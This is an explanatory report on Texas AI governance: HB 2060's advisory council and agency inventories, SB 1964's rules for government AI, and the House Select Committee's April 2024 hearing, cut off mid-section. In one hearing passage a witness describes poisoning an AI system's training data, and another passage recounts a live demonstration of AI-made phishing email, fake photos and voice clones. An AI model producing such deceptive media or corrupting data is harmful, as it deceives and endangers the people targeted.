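# Texas HB 2060, the AI Advisory Council and the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

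## What HB 2060 created and what it required of state agencies

House Bill 2060 (HB 2060) is a 2023 Texas law that created a temporary Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council and required state agencies to list the automated systems they used in making decisions. In April 2024, the Texas House set up a separate body, the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, whose remit also included private business. People often confuse the two, partly because Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, co-chaired the Advisory Council and chaired the Select Committee. Both bodies worked before the 2025 legislative session, when Texas passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) and Senate Bill 1964 (SB 1964), a law on government use of AI.

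The Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for at most 140 days, according to the Texas Legislative Council's *Texas Legislative Glossary* (2017). Legislators use the interim, the period between regular sessions, to study subjects and prepare recommendations for the next session. A lawmaker who wants evidence before regulating something may therefore need two sessions, one to order a study, as HB 2060 did, and another to act on the findings.

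### What the state knew about its own AI

The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, supports other agencies' technology work and reports to the governor and the Legislature every two years on how state government uses computers. Its *2022 Biennial Performance Report* (2022), drawing on a questionnaire answered by about 80 agencies, found that over a third of agencies had deployed some form of "intelligent automated solutions". It also found that 85 percent placed themselves in the initial stages of adopting AI, without repeatable and defined processes for doing so. The category is loose, since DIR's glossary counts even a chatbot as AI, and the percentages do not show what the systems did or whom they affected.

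DIR had opened an AI center in 2020 to help agencies adopt the technology, but agencies did not have to use it. Most ran their own technology teams, and according to The Texas Tribune's *More than a third of state agencies are using AI*, nobody closely tracked how much AI they had deployed. Agencies had to check that their technology met the state's safety requirements, but they had no specific duty to disclose what kinds of technology they used or how they used it.

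### How the bill passed

Capriglione wrote the bill, and Sen. Tan Parker, a Republican from Flower Mound, sponsored it in the Senate. According to their statement of intent, published in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), agencies had considered AI because a 2019 law, SB 64, encouraged them to, and the Legislature had few tools for overseeing the results. Three of the bill's seven sponsors were Democrats, according to *TX HB2060* (2023), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

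The House State Affairs Committee heard the bill on 22 March 2023 and approved a revised version five days later, according to the Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2023). The committee vote was 11 to 0. The full House passed the bill on 20 April by 137 to 10, with one member present but not voting, and the Senate passed it on 24 May by 30 to 1. Gov. Greg Abbott signed it on 12 June, as the Office of the Texas Governor announced in *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2023). Both chambers had passed the bill with the two-thirds majority needed for immediate effect, so the law was in force by 13 June rather than in September.

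According to the House Research Organization's *HB 2060 bill analysis* (2023), supporters mainly argued that legislators did not know enough about AI in state government to oversee it, because many agencies had no connection to DIR's voluntary program. Supporters also argued that AI could speed up decisions but also infringe liberties or perpetuate bias, and that the council would cease to exist once it finished its task.

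The House Research Organization's analysis gives the case against HB 2060 in one sentence: a new, specific state entity was not necessarily the best way to address concerns about government AI. The analysis gives no alternative, but the Legislature could have added detailed questions about AI to the questionnaire DIR already sent agencies. Nobody seems to have argued this in committee. The analysis lists four witnesses (two for the bill, one against, and one neutral, from DIR), all of whom registered without testifying.

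### What counted as an automated decision system

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* defines AI systems and automated decision systems separately.

The act defines an AI system as one that can take in data about an environment and interpret it, either to act or to imitate intelligent behavior toward a given goal. The system must also be able to learn, adapting its behavior by analyzing how its earlier actions changed that environment. A strict reader could argue that the learning requirement excludes a language model that engineers train once and then leave fixed, because such a model does not adjust itself to the effects of its answers.

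The act defines an automated decision system as an algorithm, with or without machine learning, that "uses data-based analytics to make or support governmental decisions, judgments, or conclusions". A simple scoring formula that ranks businesses for inspection would qualify, because "algorithm" in the act means any computerized set of steps for accomplishing a task. The act distinguishes an "automated final decision system", which decides without human intervention, from an "automated support decision system", which gives information to a person who makes the final decision.

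HB 2060 directed the Advisory Council to study and monitor AI systems, but it required agencies to report automated decision systems. An agency would have to list the inspection formula even though the formula doesn't learn from data. The council might study a translation tool that does, but an agency wouldn't have to list the tool if no governmental decision depended on it.

### The Advisory Council's seats and duties

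The council had seven members. The speaker of the House appointed a representative and the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appointed a senator, and these two served as co-chairs. The seats went to the bill's own author and sponsor, Capriglione and Parker, as the trade publication Industry Insider reported. DIR's executive director or a designee held another seat. The governor filled the remaining four with:

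- an academic specializing in ethics
- an academic specializing in AI systems
- an expert on law enforcement's use of AI
- an expert in constitutional and legal rights

Members received no pay or reimbursement for expenses, and DIR provided administrative support. The council had no seat reserved for an agency that runs benefit programs or for people who apply to them, though the rights expert came closest to representing applicants.

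The act required the council to assess whether Texas needed a code of ethics for AI in state government. The council also had to review the agencies' inventory reports, considering residents' constitutional and legal rights and the benefits, liabilities and risks for the state, and recommend steps that agencies could take without further legislation. The council could not make rules or stop an agency from using a system.

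The council's report to the Legislature was due on 1 December 2024. It had to summarize the council's findings from the inventories and national bodies' recommendations on government AI, and assess how such AI affected residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. The council also had to recommend any policies needed to protect residents' privacy and other interests, to keep government AI from causing or compounding unfair discrimination, and to spread knowledge of the technology among workers while promoting its ethical development. Members could include anything else they thought relevant.

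### The inventory report

Appointments to the council were due by 1 October 2023 and its first meeting by 1 November. By 1 March 2024 the council had to consult DIR and prescribe the form of the inventory report. Agencies had until 1 July to submit it, which left the council five months to read the inventories and write its own report.

The report had to cover nine items for each automated decision system that an agency was developing, using or buying. Item 1 was the system's name and vendor. Item 2 was its general capabilities, including foreseeable ones beyond the agency's planned use, and whether it had or might have independent decision-making powers. Items 3 to 5 covered the data the system used, how that data was generated, collected and processed, and what the system was likely to produce. Item 6 covered testing and bias. Item 7 covered the system's purpose, the decisions involved,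 whether it was classified as "final" or "support", and any evidence for its benefits. Item 8 covered secure storage and plans to share data or access. Item 9 covered costs, savings and funding sources.

Texas 2036, a policy group that had registered in support of the bill, singled out item 6 as notable in *The AI Advisory Council*. Under this item, an agency had to disclose whether an independent third party had tested the system, whether the system had a known bias, or whether it was untested for bias. The idea is good but the drafting is awkward, because the three answers overlap and leave gaps. An outside tester may have found the known bias, so two answers would apply. Independent testing might have covered security but not bias. An agency that had tested for bias in-house and found none has no answer that fits. An agency could also comply fully by writing "untested" for every system,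 since the act did not require any testing.

Much of this wording appeared earlier in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1655* (2019), which has nearly identical definitions and the same three-way bias item. The match is too close for coincidence, although the language may have reached Texas through another state's bill. The Washington bill also called for details on whether a system notified the people it affected, whether the agency could explain a decision in lay terms, and whether a person could appeal to a human. Texas agencies had to report a good deal about a system's data and budget, but nothing on those three points.

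### A worked example: Larry the chatbot

When jobless claims surged in March 2020, the Texas Workforce Commission (TWC) added a chatbot to its website, named Larry after the agency's late former head, Larry Temple. RTInsights' *States Deploy Chatbots to Meet COVID Demands* reports that Larry was built in four days. According to TWC's *AI in the Workplace* (2024), the chatbot began with the 20 most common questions about unemployment insurance. People typed a question, and language-processing software picked the best match from answers staff had already written. Larry had handled more than 21 million questions by March 2023, when the agency introduced a newer version.

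Accounts differ on how claimants could use the chatbot Larry. Government Technology's *Texas Uses Chatbots to Manage Uptick in Unemployment Calls* describes claimants entering their information in the chat instead of waiting on the phone. The launch announcement, which ran in the Hays Free Press as *Virtual assistant 'Larry the Chat Bot' brings automated solution to claims backlog*, mentions help with signing up and instant answers to common questions.

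The table uses these public accounts to fill in the form for the original Larry. It is an illustration, not a report the agency filed. By the 2024 deadline, the newer version had replaced the original.

| Item | Illustrative entry for Larry |
|---|---|
| 1. Name and vendor | Larry the Chat Bot, with the name of the firm that built it |
| 2. Capabilities | Matches typed questions to prewritten answers and takes call-back requests. Could extend to other agency programs, and later did. No independent decision-making powers |
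| 3. Data inputs | Users' questions, contact details for call-backs and, if Government Technology is right, claim information |
| 4. How data arises | Users type on the agency's website and software interprets the wording |
| 5. Data produced | Records of questions and answers. The Texas Workforce Commission ranked the most common messages, and "I need to talk to someone" came first |
| 6. Testing and bias | "Untested for bias", unless the agency could point to a test |
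| 7. Purpose | Help people apply and free up phone lines. "Support" at most |
| 8. Storage and sharing | For the agency to supply |
| 9. Costs and savings | Figures for the agency to supply. Larry replaced no employees |

Whether Larry belonged on the list at all is harder to settle. The governmental decision is whether someone gets benefits, and Larry did not make that decision or advise the person who did. But the act also covers "judgments" and "conclusions", and choosing which official answer to give a claimant could count as one. A poorly matched answer might lead someone to file late. If claimants did enter claim details in the chat, Larry also gathered facts that staff later relied on, though passing facts along is hardly "data-based analytics". The narrower reading, which would exclude Larry, seems better, even though Larry is the only system that the bill's statement of intent mentions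 by name.

Another TWC system, IntegrityCentral, is easier to classify. It is clearly a support system because it searches child care program data for statistical anomalies, and staff of local workforce boards then investigate possible fraud.

Borderline calls like Larry's can determine how long an inventory is. Washington State's technology agency, WaTech, told agencies in its *Automating Decision-Making System (ADS) Definition Guidance* (2022) to leave out systems that only apply criteria written into law, such as eligibility to title a vehicle. HB 2060 has no such exception. Washington's 2022 inventory identified 31 automated decision systems among 6,125 applications, and some agencies answered "unsure" or left the question blank (WaTech, 2023). California limited its inventory to "high-risk" systems, and the 204 state agencies it asked reported none, according to the California Department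 of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026). A short list from a Texas agency could likewise mean that it had few systems or that it read the definition narrowly.

### Limits in the text

Agencies in the executive and legislative branches of state government had to file an inventory. Courts, cities, counties and school districts did not, so a risk score that a county used would not appear. The Texas Legislative Council's *Summary of Enactments* (2024) refers to "executive and judicial branch" agencies when describing whose systems the advisory council would study. The act's inventory section separately specifies which branches had to file.

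Agencies had to file only once. An agency that bought a new system in August 2024 did not have to update its list, and there was no penalty for filing late, badly or not at all. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* changed this by having DIR collect an inventory of AI systems along with the other technology data it gathers from each agency.

Agencies sent their inventories to the Department of Information Resources, the council and the House and Senate committees responsible for state technology, but the act did not require anyone to publish them. A resident who wanted to know which systems an agency used would probably have had to request the inventory under the Texas Public Information Act.

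The council ceased to exist on 1 January 2025, when the whole subchapter expired, including the definitions and the inventory requirement. The next regular session opened on 14 January, so legislators would have the council's report by then but could not question the council about it.

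## What the Advisory Council heard and reported, and the rules for state agencies that followed

State leaders missed HB 2060's deadlines of 1 October 2023 for appointing the Advisory Council and 1 November for its first meeting. Gov. Greg Abbott, Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick and House Speaker Dade Phelan made their appointments in February 2024, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future*. The council held its first substantive meeting on 21 March.

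The later deadlines did not change, so the council had a little over eight months to produce its report instead of thirteen. The 1 March date for prescribing the inventory form had already passed. Members may have agreed on the form at an earlier organizational session, since the Tribune wrote that the council had been meeting for less than a month.

### Who sat on the council

Amanda Crawford, DIR's executive director and the state's chief information officer, took the agency's seat alongside the co-chairs, Capriglione and Parker. Abbott chose the other four, whom DeShong, in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council*, describes:

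- John Bash, a former U.S. attorney and co-managing partner of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's Austin office
- Mark Stone, chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System
- Dean Teffer, a cybersecurity expert and chief technology officer of Cyber Sainik in Austin
- Angela Wilkins, executive director of Rice University's Ken Kennedy Institute, which leads research on AI, data and computing

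DeShong doesn't match these people to the seats in the law. Wilkins best fits the seat for an academic specializing in AI systems, and Bash the one for an expert in constitutional and legal rights, though Bash, a former federal prosecutor, could also have taken the law enforcement seat. That leaves Stone and Teffer as the ethics academic and the expert on law enforcement's use of AI, but neither person's job is an obvious match. Stone worked for a university system, but running its technology is very different from studying ethics. Earlier work may explain the choices, but on job titles alone the council seems strong on technology and weak on ethics, even though the law's first task for it was to assess whether Texas needed a code of ethics.

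The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, welcomed the appointments. It complained that agencies had for years used AI without transparency in decisions affecting taxpayers.

### What the agencies told the council

Four agencies testified at the three-hour meeting on 21 March: DIR, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), the Texas Workforce Commission and the Teacher Retirement System. Jennie Hoelscher, a privacy attorney at DIR, told the council that some agencies had very restrictive rules on AI, while others were very open to employees using generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). John Hoffman, DIR's chief technology officer, said agencies had mostly used AI to get more done with limited resources.

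The Tribune reported that TxDOT was testing or using software that analyzes traffic camera video to detect crashes, debris and pedestrians on highways, so that crews can get there sooner. The software also measures traffic volume and speeds. TxDOT also had AI projects for processing invoices and managing users' access to its systems, and it was exploring chatbots, fleet assessment and predictions of where crashes were likely.

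Hours after the meeting, Capriglione said on a panel at the Texas Public Policy Foundation's policy summit that one agency was processing invoices in 13 seconds instead of two to three weeks, with better accuracy. The Tribune doesn't name the agency, though TxDOT had listed automated invoicing among its uses. The two figures may well measure different things, since two to three weeks seems to include the time an invoice waits in a queue, while 13 seconds seems to cover only the computer's step. If an employee still has to approve the payment, the saving is smaller. Capriglione's quoted remarks include no error rates.

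None of the March examples in the Tribune's account involved a decision about a particular person's benefits or rights. The agencies with more of that power came later. TAHP's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council Meeting 06.06.24* (2024), a notice from a trade group for health insurers, lists the witnesses for June:

- the Department of Family and Protective Services, which investigates child abuse
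- the Health and Human Services Commission, which runs Medicaid and food aid
- the Office of the Attorney General
- the Department of Public Safety
- the Department of Criminal Justice, which runs the prisons
- the Department of Insurance

The council also met in May, when the Texas Education Agency and the Employees Retirement System presumably testified. DeShong's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories* lists the witnesses in agenda order and places those two agencies between the March and June groups. At least 12 agencies testified over the three meetings. Neither DeShong nor TAHP's notice describes what the May and June witnesses said, although the council posted videos of its meetings on its website. The written record therefore gives the most detail on traffic cameras and invoices, and the least on child welfare, benefits and prisons.

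### The final report and the inventory results

The council's report to the Legislature, due on 1 December 2024, does not turn up in ordinary web searches. Nor do results from the inventories, such as how many agencies filed, how many systems they listed, or how many of those systems they marked as untested for bias. The state's Legislative Reference Library may hold a copy of the report. Without one, it is hard to establish what the council concluded or whether it delivered the report on time.

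The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024), dated 20 December, describes the council's mandate but includes no findings from the council. Patrick had assigned the committee to monitor those findings, and DIR had briefed it in August on the council's work. The committee recommended an ethical code of conduct for state agencies, but this was its own recommendation and does not show what the council thought.

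There is better evidence for what Parker thought. In the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024), a press release from the day of the March meeting, Parker's office said the discussions had highlighted the need for a comprehensive code of ethics. No agency's inventory was due for another three months, so the release is evidence of which way a co-chair leaned at the start, not of what the inventories revealed.

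The co-chairs also had legislation in mind from that first day. Parker counted at least seven or eight ideas for bills in the morning's testimony, and Capriglione counted 10 or a dozen. The Tribune's list of possibilities included naming a state agency to write AI policy and creating a separate AI policy office. In 2025 the two men carried bills that did something close to both by assigning the policy writing to DIR and setting up an AI division inside it.

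### Three bills to fill the gap

After HB 2060 expired, Rep. Brian Harrison's HB 3808 proposed reviving the council. The bill's text on LegiPlex (2025), a bill-tracking service, repeats HB 2060's duties almost unchanged, but sets a new report deadline of 1 December 2026 and adds the governor as a recipient. It also proposes an AI "learning laboratory". The bill seems to have failed. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes the AI programs and bodies that Texas created in 2025 but mentions no revived council.

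Parker wrote SB 1964, which makes rules for government AI permanent, and Capriglione sponsored it in the House. The Senate passed it 31 to 0 on 28 April 2025, the House passed an amended version 104 to 6 a month later, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 1. It became law on 20 June, according to BillTrack50's *TX SB1964* (2025), and took effect on 1 September.

The two swapped roles for House Bill 2818 (HB 2818), with Capriglione as author and Parker as Senate sponsor. The new AI division's job is to help state agencies and DIR's other customers use AI, according to Texas 2036's *Strengthening Texas’ Digital Infrastructure* (2025). One aim is to use generative AI to help modernize or replace agencies' aging computer systems, according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 2818*, which gives an estimated cost of about $8.1 million through August 2027. These laws share section numbers. According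 to Counsel Stack, a legal database, HB 2818 has its own sections 2054.701 to 2054.705, so a citation to section 2054.702 alone could mean either law.

### What SB 1964 covers

The Texas Legislature defined an AI system in SB 1964 as a machine-based system that infers, from the information it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This changes which systems agencies have to list. A language model that engineers train once and then leave fixed now qualifies, because the definition allows for "varying levels" of adaptiveness after deployment. In 2024, agencies had to list handwritten formulas that score businesses for inspection. They probably no longer have to, because these formulas infer nothing. The totals in the state's old and new inventories would therefore not be comparable.

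The tougher rules apply to heightened scrutiny AI systems. These are systems specifically intended to make a consequential decision, or to be a controlling factor in one. A consequential decision here is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it is the principal basis for the decision or if it could change the outcome. The law then excludes systems intended to:

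- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- do preparatory work for an assessment relevant to the decision
- detect patterns in decision-making, or departures from earlier patterns

The exclusion for preparatory work could be large. For example, an alert from IntegrityCentral, the Workforce Commission's fraud-detection software for child care programs, might start an investigation after which someone loses child care aid, so the alert could change the outcome. But the agency could argue that the alert only prepares for an assessment by staff. The agency would probably win that argument, since a system that fits an exclusion falls outside the definition.

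The phrase "access to a government service" further limits which systems an agency must assess. An agency might use AI to help police identify a suspect or to help prison staff assign inmates to housing. Those uses can affect a person more than a delayed benefit does, but on an ordinary reading they don't decide whether the person gets a service. The agency would have to list the system but not assess it for unlawful harm. HB 2060's inventory, by contrast, covered "governmental decisions" of any kind.

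The table sets the two laws side by side.

| Subject | HB 2060 (2023) | SB 1964 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Executive and legislative agencies | State agencies. Local governments review their heightened scrutiny systems and give DIR the review if it asks |
| What they list | Automated decision systems, with or without machine learning | AI systems, with heightened scrutiny systems identified |
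| How often | Once, by 1 July 2024 | As part of regular technology reviews |
| Bias | Agencies disclose independent testing, known bias or no testing | Agencies or vendors assess heightened scrutiny systems for risks of unlawful harm |
| Code of ethics | The council considers whether Texas needs one | DIR writes one, and state agencies and local governments must adopt it |
| Risk standards | None | DIR sets minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems |
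| Notice to the public | None | A standard notice for public-facing systems and those that are a controlling factor in consequential decisions |
| Complaints | None | A web page run by the attorney general |
| Advisory body | Seven members, including two legislators and a rights expert | Eight members: six from state agencies and two public members with technology expertise |
| Enforcement | None | The attorney general can seek a court order, and agencies can void vendors' contracts |
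| Expiry | 1 January 2025 | None |

The minimum standards require an agency to document a heightened scrutiny system's security risks, performance and transparency measures before deploying it, and again whenever the agency materially changes the system, the data or the intended use. Both the standards and the code must follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

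SB 1964 is stronger than HB 2060 on most rows of the table, but public access to information about bias may have gotten worse. Residents could probably have requested the testing status that agencies reported under HB 2060. SB 1964 replaces that disclosure with an assessment of "unlawful harm", meaning illegal harm to a member of a legally protected group, and exempts these assessments from the Public Information Act. The Senate committee had wanted each agency to publish a report every two years on its AI systems, including their data inputs and decision-making processes. SB 1964 requires inventories but does not require agencies to publish them.

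The new advisory board's duties also differ from the old council's. They are to share information, find places where AI could reduce administrative work, speed up purchasing, and recommend removing rules that restrict innovation. The board has no seat reserved for an expert in ethics or legal rights. Most members come from agencies that may be using AI themselves, so scrutiny has to come from DIR and the attorney general.

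### The objection that it expands bureaucracy

Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964*, a vote recommendation from a group that favors limited government, urged lawmakers to reject the bill. The group objected that the bill would create new administrative structures, give DIR broad rulemaking power without enough legislative control, and burden companies that sell AI to the state. It argued that small firms might stay out of the market, leaving it to larger ones that could absorb the cost of compliance. The group's article *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* warned of "steep costs, vague mandates" and growing state authority in the session's AI bills.

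The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated the bill's cost at $7,280,205 through August 2027. According to Texas Policy Research, the estimate included 10 new DIR employees and $500,000 a year in storage and computing for the sandbox, a program for testing AI. The group also describes a committee version that dropped the advisory board, the sandbox, the complaints page and the public notices, all of which are in the final law.

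Supporters answered that existing law did not adequately address transparency, accountability and individual rights when government uses AI. In their statement of intent, included in the Senate Research Center's analysis of the bill, they also predicted more efficient government and greater public trust, but they did not discuss the cost. HB 2060 is probably a better answer to the cost objection, because Texas had just tried a cheaper approach under that law, with unpaid council members and a single round of inventories, and the results are now hard to find.

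The worry about small vendors is harder to dismiss, since a risk assessment may cost a startup nearly as much as it costs a large contractor. SB 1964 softens the penalties somewhat by giving a vendor that breaks the rules two 30-day periods to fix the problem before the agency can void the contract. The state can bar a vendor from future contracts only after more than one of its contracts has been voided this way. Texas Policy Research also thought the bill did too little for the people affected. It called the protections "procedural" and said they lacked clear means of redress.

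### DIR's rules and the first year

DIR published a draft code of ethics on 7 November 2025. Abbott appointed the eight members of the advisory board the same day, according to Educate Texas' *November 2025 AI Policy Cheat Sheet* (2025), so the board is very unlikely to have shaped the draft. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, reported that the members included Heather Hall, the Workforce Commission's chief information officer.

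The draft had seven principles: human oversight, fairness, accuracy, redress, transparency, privacy and security. GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* reports that the draft would require agencies to be able to switch off a system that malfunctions or causes harm, and would bar them from presenting an AI system as human. Agencies would also have to document how each system meets the principles and give people a way to challenge or appeal adverse outcomes of AI-driven decisions.

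That last requirement fills part of a gap in HB 2060, whose inventory form didn't ask about notice, explanations or appeals. SB 1964 now requires notice and lets a person who files a complaint request an explanation from DIR, and the draft code adds an appeal. An explanation from DIR after a complaint is still weaker than one from the agency that made the decision.

DIR's board adopted the code and the minimum standards in February 2026, as part of Chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code. At a board meeting on 21 May, David Escamilla of DIR said state agencies should adopt their own AI ethics policies by August, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. DIR had also published the standard public notice, titled AI System Facts. Agencies fill it in and don't send it to DIR for review, so a vague or mistaken notice could stay up until someone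 complains.

A separate 2025 law, House Bill 3512, requires certain state and local employees to complete certified AI training every year. DIR had to certify at least five programs. By early May it had received 87 applications, approved 57 and turned down 21, and by late August it had approved more than 100. DIR's own free course on YouTube had more than 60,000 views. Employees will probably have no trouble finding a course, but these figures are weak evidence that the courses improve anyone's judgment.

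DIR's 2026 Information Resources Deployment Review, a survey of agencies' technology, is the closest successor to the 2024 inventories. DIR added questions on whether each reported business application uses AI, whether it involves heightened scrutiny AI, and what the agency has done to reduce the risks. GovTech's account mentions no question about bias testing. Every agency took part between January and March, and DIR expected to finish its report in the fall.

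The sandbox started more slowly. It lets agencies and vendors test AI systems for a limited time without complying with every regulation that would otherwise apply. Vendors must submit a risk assessment and a plan for dealing with any harm that testing uncovers. DIR tried the sandbox internally first. By late August 2026 it had begun work with six agencies, all at an early stage. Tony Sauerhoff, by then DIR's executive director, said several more were interested. The new AI division was still building its operations. Under SB 1964, DIR's first report to the Legislature on the sandbox and the attorney general's first report on complaints about AI were due by 30 November 2026.

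## The House Select Committee: its hearings and its report of May 2024

On 2 April 2024, while the Advisory Council was still hearing from state agencies, House Speaker Dade Phelan issued a proclamation creating the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. Unlike the council, the Select Committee was to look at private companies as well as state government.

The proclamation gave the committee four charges, which appear in the Texas House's *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024):

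- examine the current state of AI and emerging technologies and how public and private actors use them
- determine their impact on sectors including employment, health care, homeland and national security, and transportation
- identify what policy would need to consider for public and private actors to deploy them responsibly
- formulate recommendations for legislative, policy, regulatory and remedial action

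Phelan mentioned data privacy and cybersecurity as particular concerns in the announcement, which a local news site ran as *Walle appointed to important A.I. Select Committee* (2024). He appointed three Republicans and two Democrats. Texas Policy Research lists their parties and home towns. The Republicans were Jeff Leach of Allen, Angelia Orr of Itasca and Capriglione, who was the chair. The Democrats were Oscar Longoria of Mission and Armando Walle of Houston. The committee had no senators, agency heads or outside experts. All five members would be able to vote on any bills that came out of its work if they were re-elected.

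The first report was due on 16 May, 44 days after the proclamation. The committee held one hearing before then, on 29 April, which left it 17 days to write the report.

### The hearing of 29 April

Twelve witnesses spoke, according to the Texas House's *Witness List* (2024). Minutes from the Texas House (2024) show that the hearing ran from 10:05 a.m. to 3:26 p.m. and included some public testimony on elections. The public otherwise took little part, with three online comments recorded in the Texas House's *Compilation of Public Comments* (2024). The committee had also invited comments on the ethics of AI but received none, and the minutes show no panel on the subject.

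Matthew Lease, a professor of information and computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the introduction. He sorted AI systems by how much of a decision they leave to people. A weather forecast predicts, a shopping site recommends, and a spam filter decides by itself. HB 2060 had similarly distinguished between "support" and "final" decision systems. Lease also warned against expecting perfection. He said self-driving cars will always have some crashes, so it is more useful to ask when they will have fewer than human drivers.

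Lease mainly argued that poor data produces poor AI, because a model picks up the biases and gaps in its training data. People in rural areas with limited internet access, for example, may hardly appear in that data. Lease recommended that developers disclose where their training data comes from and that people review AI's output in critical decisions. Disclosure might help a researcher look for bias across a whole system, but it would be of little use to a rejected job applicant. Human review could help that applicant if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the software.

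Lt. Gen. Richard Coffman of Army Futures Command described military uses of AI such as identifying targets, estimating collateral damage and detecting chemical weapons. Coffman's firmest claim was that military AI should never be fully autonomous, and that people should set its limits and review its output. A state legislature has no authority over Army weapons, so Texas could act only on Coffman's more general recommendations, such as teaching the public to recognize false AI content, working with universities on research, and protecting personal data.

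Lt. Steven Stone, a cybercrime specialist at the Texas Department of Public Safety, told the committee about a gap in Texas law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The law applied only when the child was recognizable as an actual person. Stone asked legislators to base the offense on what the image depicts, whether or not anyone can identify a victim. AI also helps investigators sort large volumes of evidence and identify victims of child sexual abuse. In addition, he wanted better public education about scams that imitate a relative's voice.

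The three election witnesses had different concerns. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the committee that nobody really knows how AI will affect elections. He said the average social media user rarely sees deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). He was more worried that people were getting worse at detecting true information, even as they got better at detecting false information. A politician can then more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

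Persily nonetheless recommended banning deepfakes in candidates' advertising, labeling AI-generated political content and curbing the use of chatbots for critical election information. A ban or a label might stop some voters from being fooled, but it might also add to the general suspicion he described if voters start to assume that anything surprising is AI-generated.

Samuel Derheimer represented Hart InterCivic, an Austin company that makes voting systems. He said the company doesn't use AI to develop them, and that voting systems in Texas reject unauthorized software and cannot connect to the internet. He saw false information about how elections work as the likelier problem. He advised election offices to secure their email and accounts, and to have a written policy on when to answer false claims, because there would be too many to answer all of them.

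Andrew Cates, a lawyer who specializes in legislative and campaign law, wanted to expand a 2019 Texas law against political deepfakes. The law covered only videos within 30 days of an election and made violations a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. Cates proposed covering photos, audio and text too, and making the offense a felony punishable by two to ten years in prison.

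Cates also asked whether laws that forbid a "person" from producing certain political ads still apply to AI-generated ads if nobody can hold copyright in AI output because it has no human author. They probably do, because copyright depends on who created a work, while an election law can punish whoever ordered or published it.

Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, demonstrated live how AI can be used to deceive people. Using a few publicly available tools and material from the internet, Hansen produced a fraudulent email tailored to Capriglione, a fake news article, fake photographs of a real person and a cloned voice. Hansen said this had been harder even six months earlier.

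Hansen used the demonstration to argue that AI had sharply reduced costs for scammers and foreign election manipulators, whom Hansen compared to small businesses. Good policy, in Hansen's view, would raise those costs again, even if it could not solve the problem. People can defeat a watermark on AI images, for example, but doing so takes time and money. Hansen preferred civil liability to criminal penalties, which might be too severe, and thought malicious intent would be hard to prove. Hansen disagreed on this with Cates, who wanted prison terms for political deepfakes, although the two never seem to have debated it.

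Drew Hamilton, who directs the Texas A&M Cybersecurity Center, described how an attacker can insert false records into the data an AI system learns from, or alter true ones. A farm that relied on corrupted soil or weather data might make harmful decisions without any sign of a break-in. Hamilton recommended continuous checks on data sources, limits on the resale of consumer data and more government oversight of how companies collect it. Hamilton also said AI could help defend utilities by detecting unusual activity.

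### Industry and advocacy groups disagree

The committee put one industry group and three advocacy groups on the last panel. Renzo Soto of TechNet, a network of technology executives, wanted Texas to restrict AI only in narrowly defined high-risk uses and to rely on existing laws against bad actors. TechNet preferred a single federal framework, but if Congress did not pass one, Soto wanted states to keep their rules compatible.

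Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wanted firmer duties, including outside audits of systems that make significant decisions, and suggested making the results public. Brookman also said people should be able to opt out of AI-driven decisions and appeal them, much as they can already dispute a credit report, and pointed out that states had usually moved faster than the federal government on technology and privacy.

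Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, focused on employment. Scherer told the committee, "Don't fetishize innovation," and argued that AI hiring tools often reinforce bias and can also choose bad employees. Scherer also argued that people should know when a system is assessing them and what it measures, and that anyone it helps to reject should get an explanation.

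Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a local digital civil liberties group, warned against rushed laws and regulation based on speculative future threats. He also objected to criminal laws against deepfakes that would catch legitimate speech such as parody. But he criticized opaque systems that influence rents and hiring, and wanted stronger legal protection from them.

On the panel "Comparing Industry and Advocacy Perspectives", Soto and Brookman agreed that companies should disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot. Soto also supported rigorous testing and independent audits. The panelists disagreed mainly about which systems the law should cover and what rights it should give people affected by a decision.

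Brookman made the stronger argument on audits, because voluntary audits are least likely to catch the companies with the most to hide. He cited Facebook and Uber as companies that had manipulated their systems to avoid scrutiny, and proposed extending laws on deceptive practices to cover companies that mislead testers. Soto's concern about scope is still reasonable, because the rights to opt out and appeal that Brookman favored would be expensive to offer for every minor automated decision. A law could address both concerns by requiring audits and appeals only for important decisions, but legislators would then have to define "important".

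### How the committee used AI to write its report

According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*, Capriglione surprised his colleagues at the start of the hearing by playing opening remarks in AI clones of their voices, with words taken from their legislative websites.

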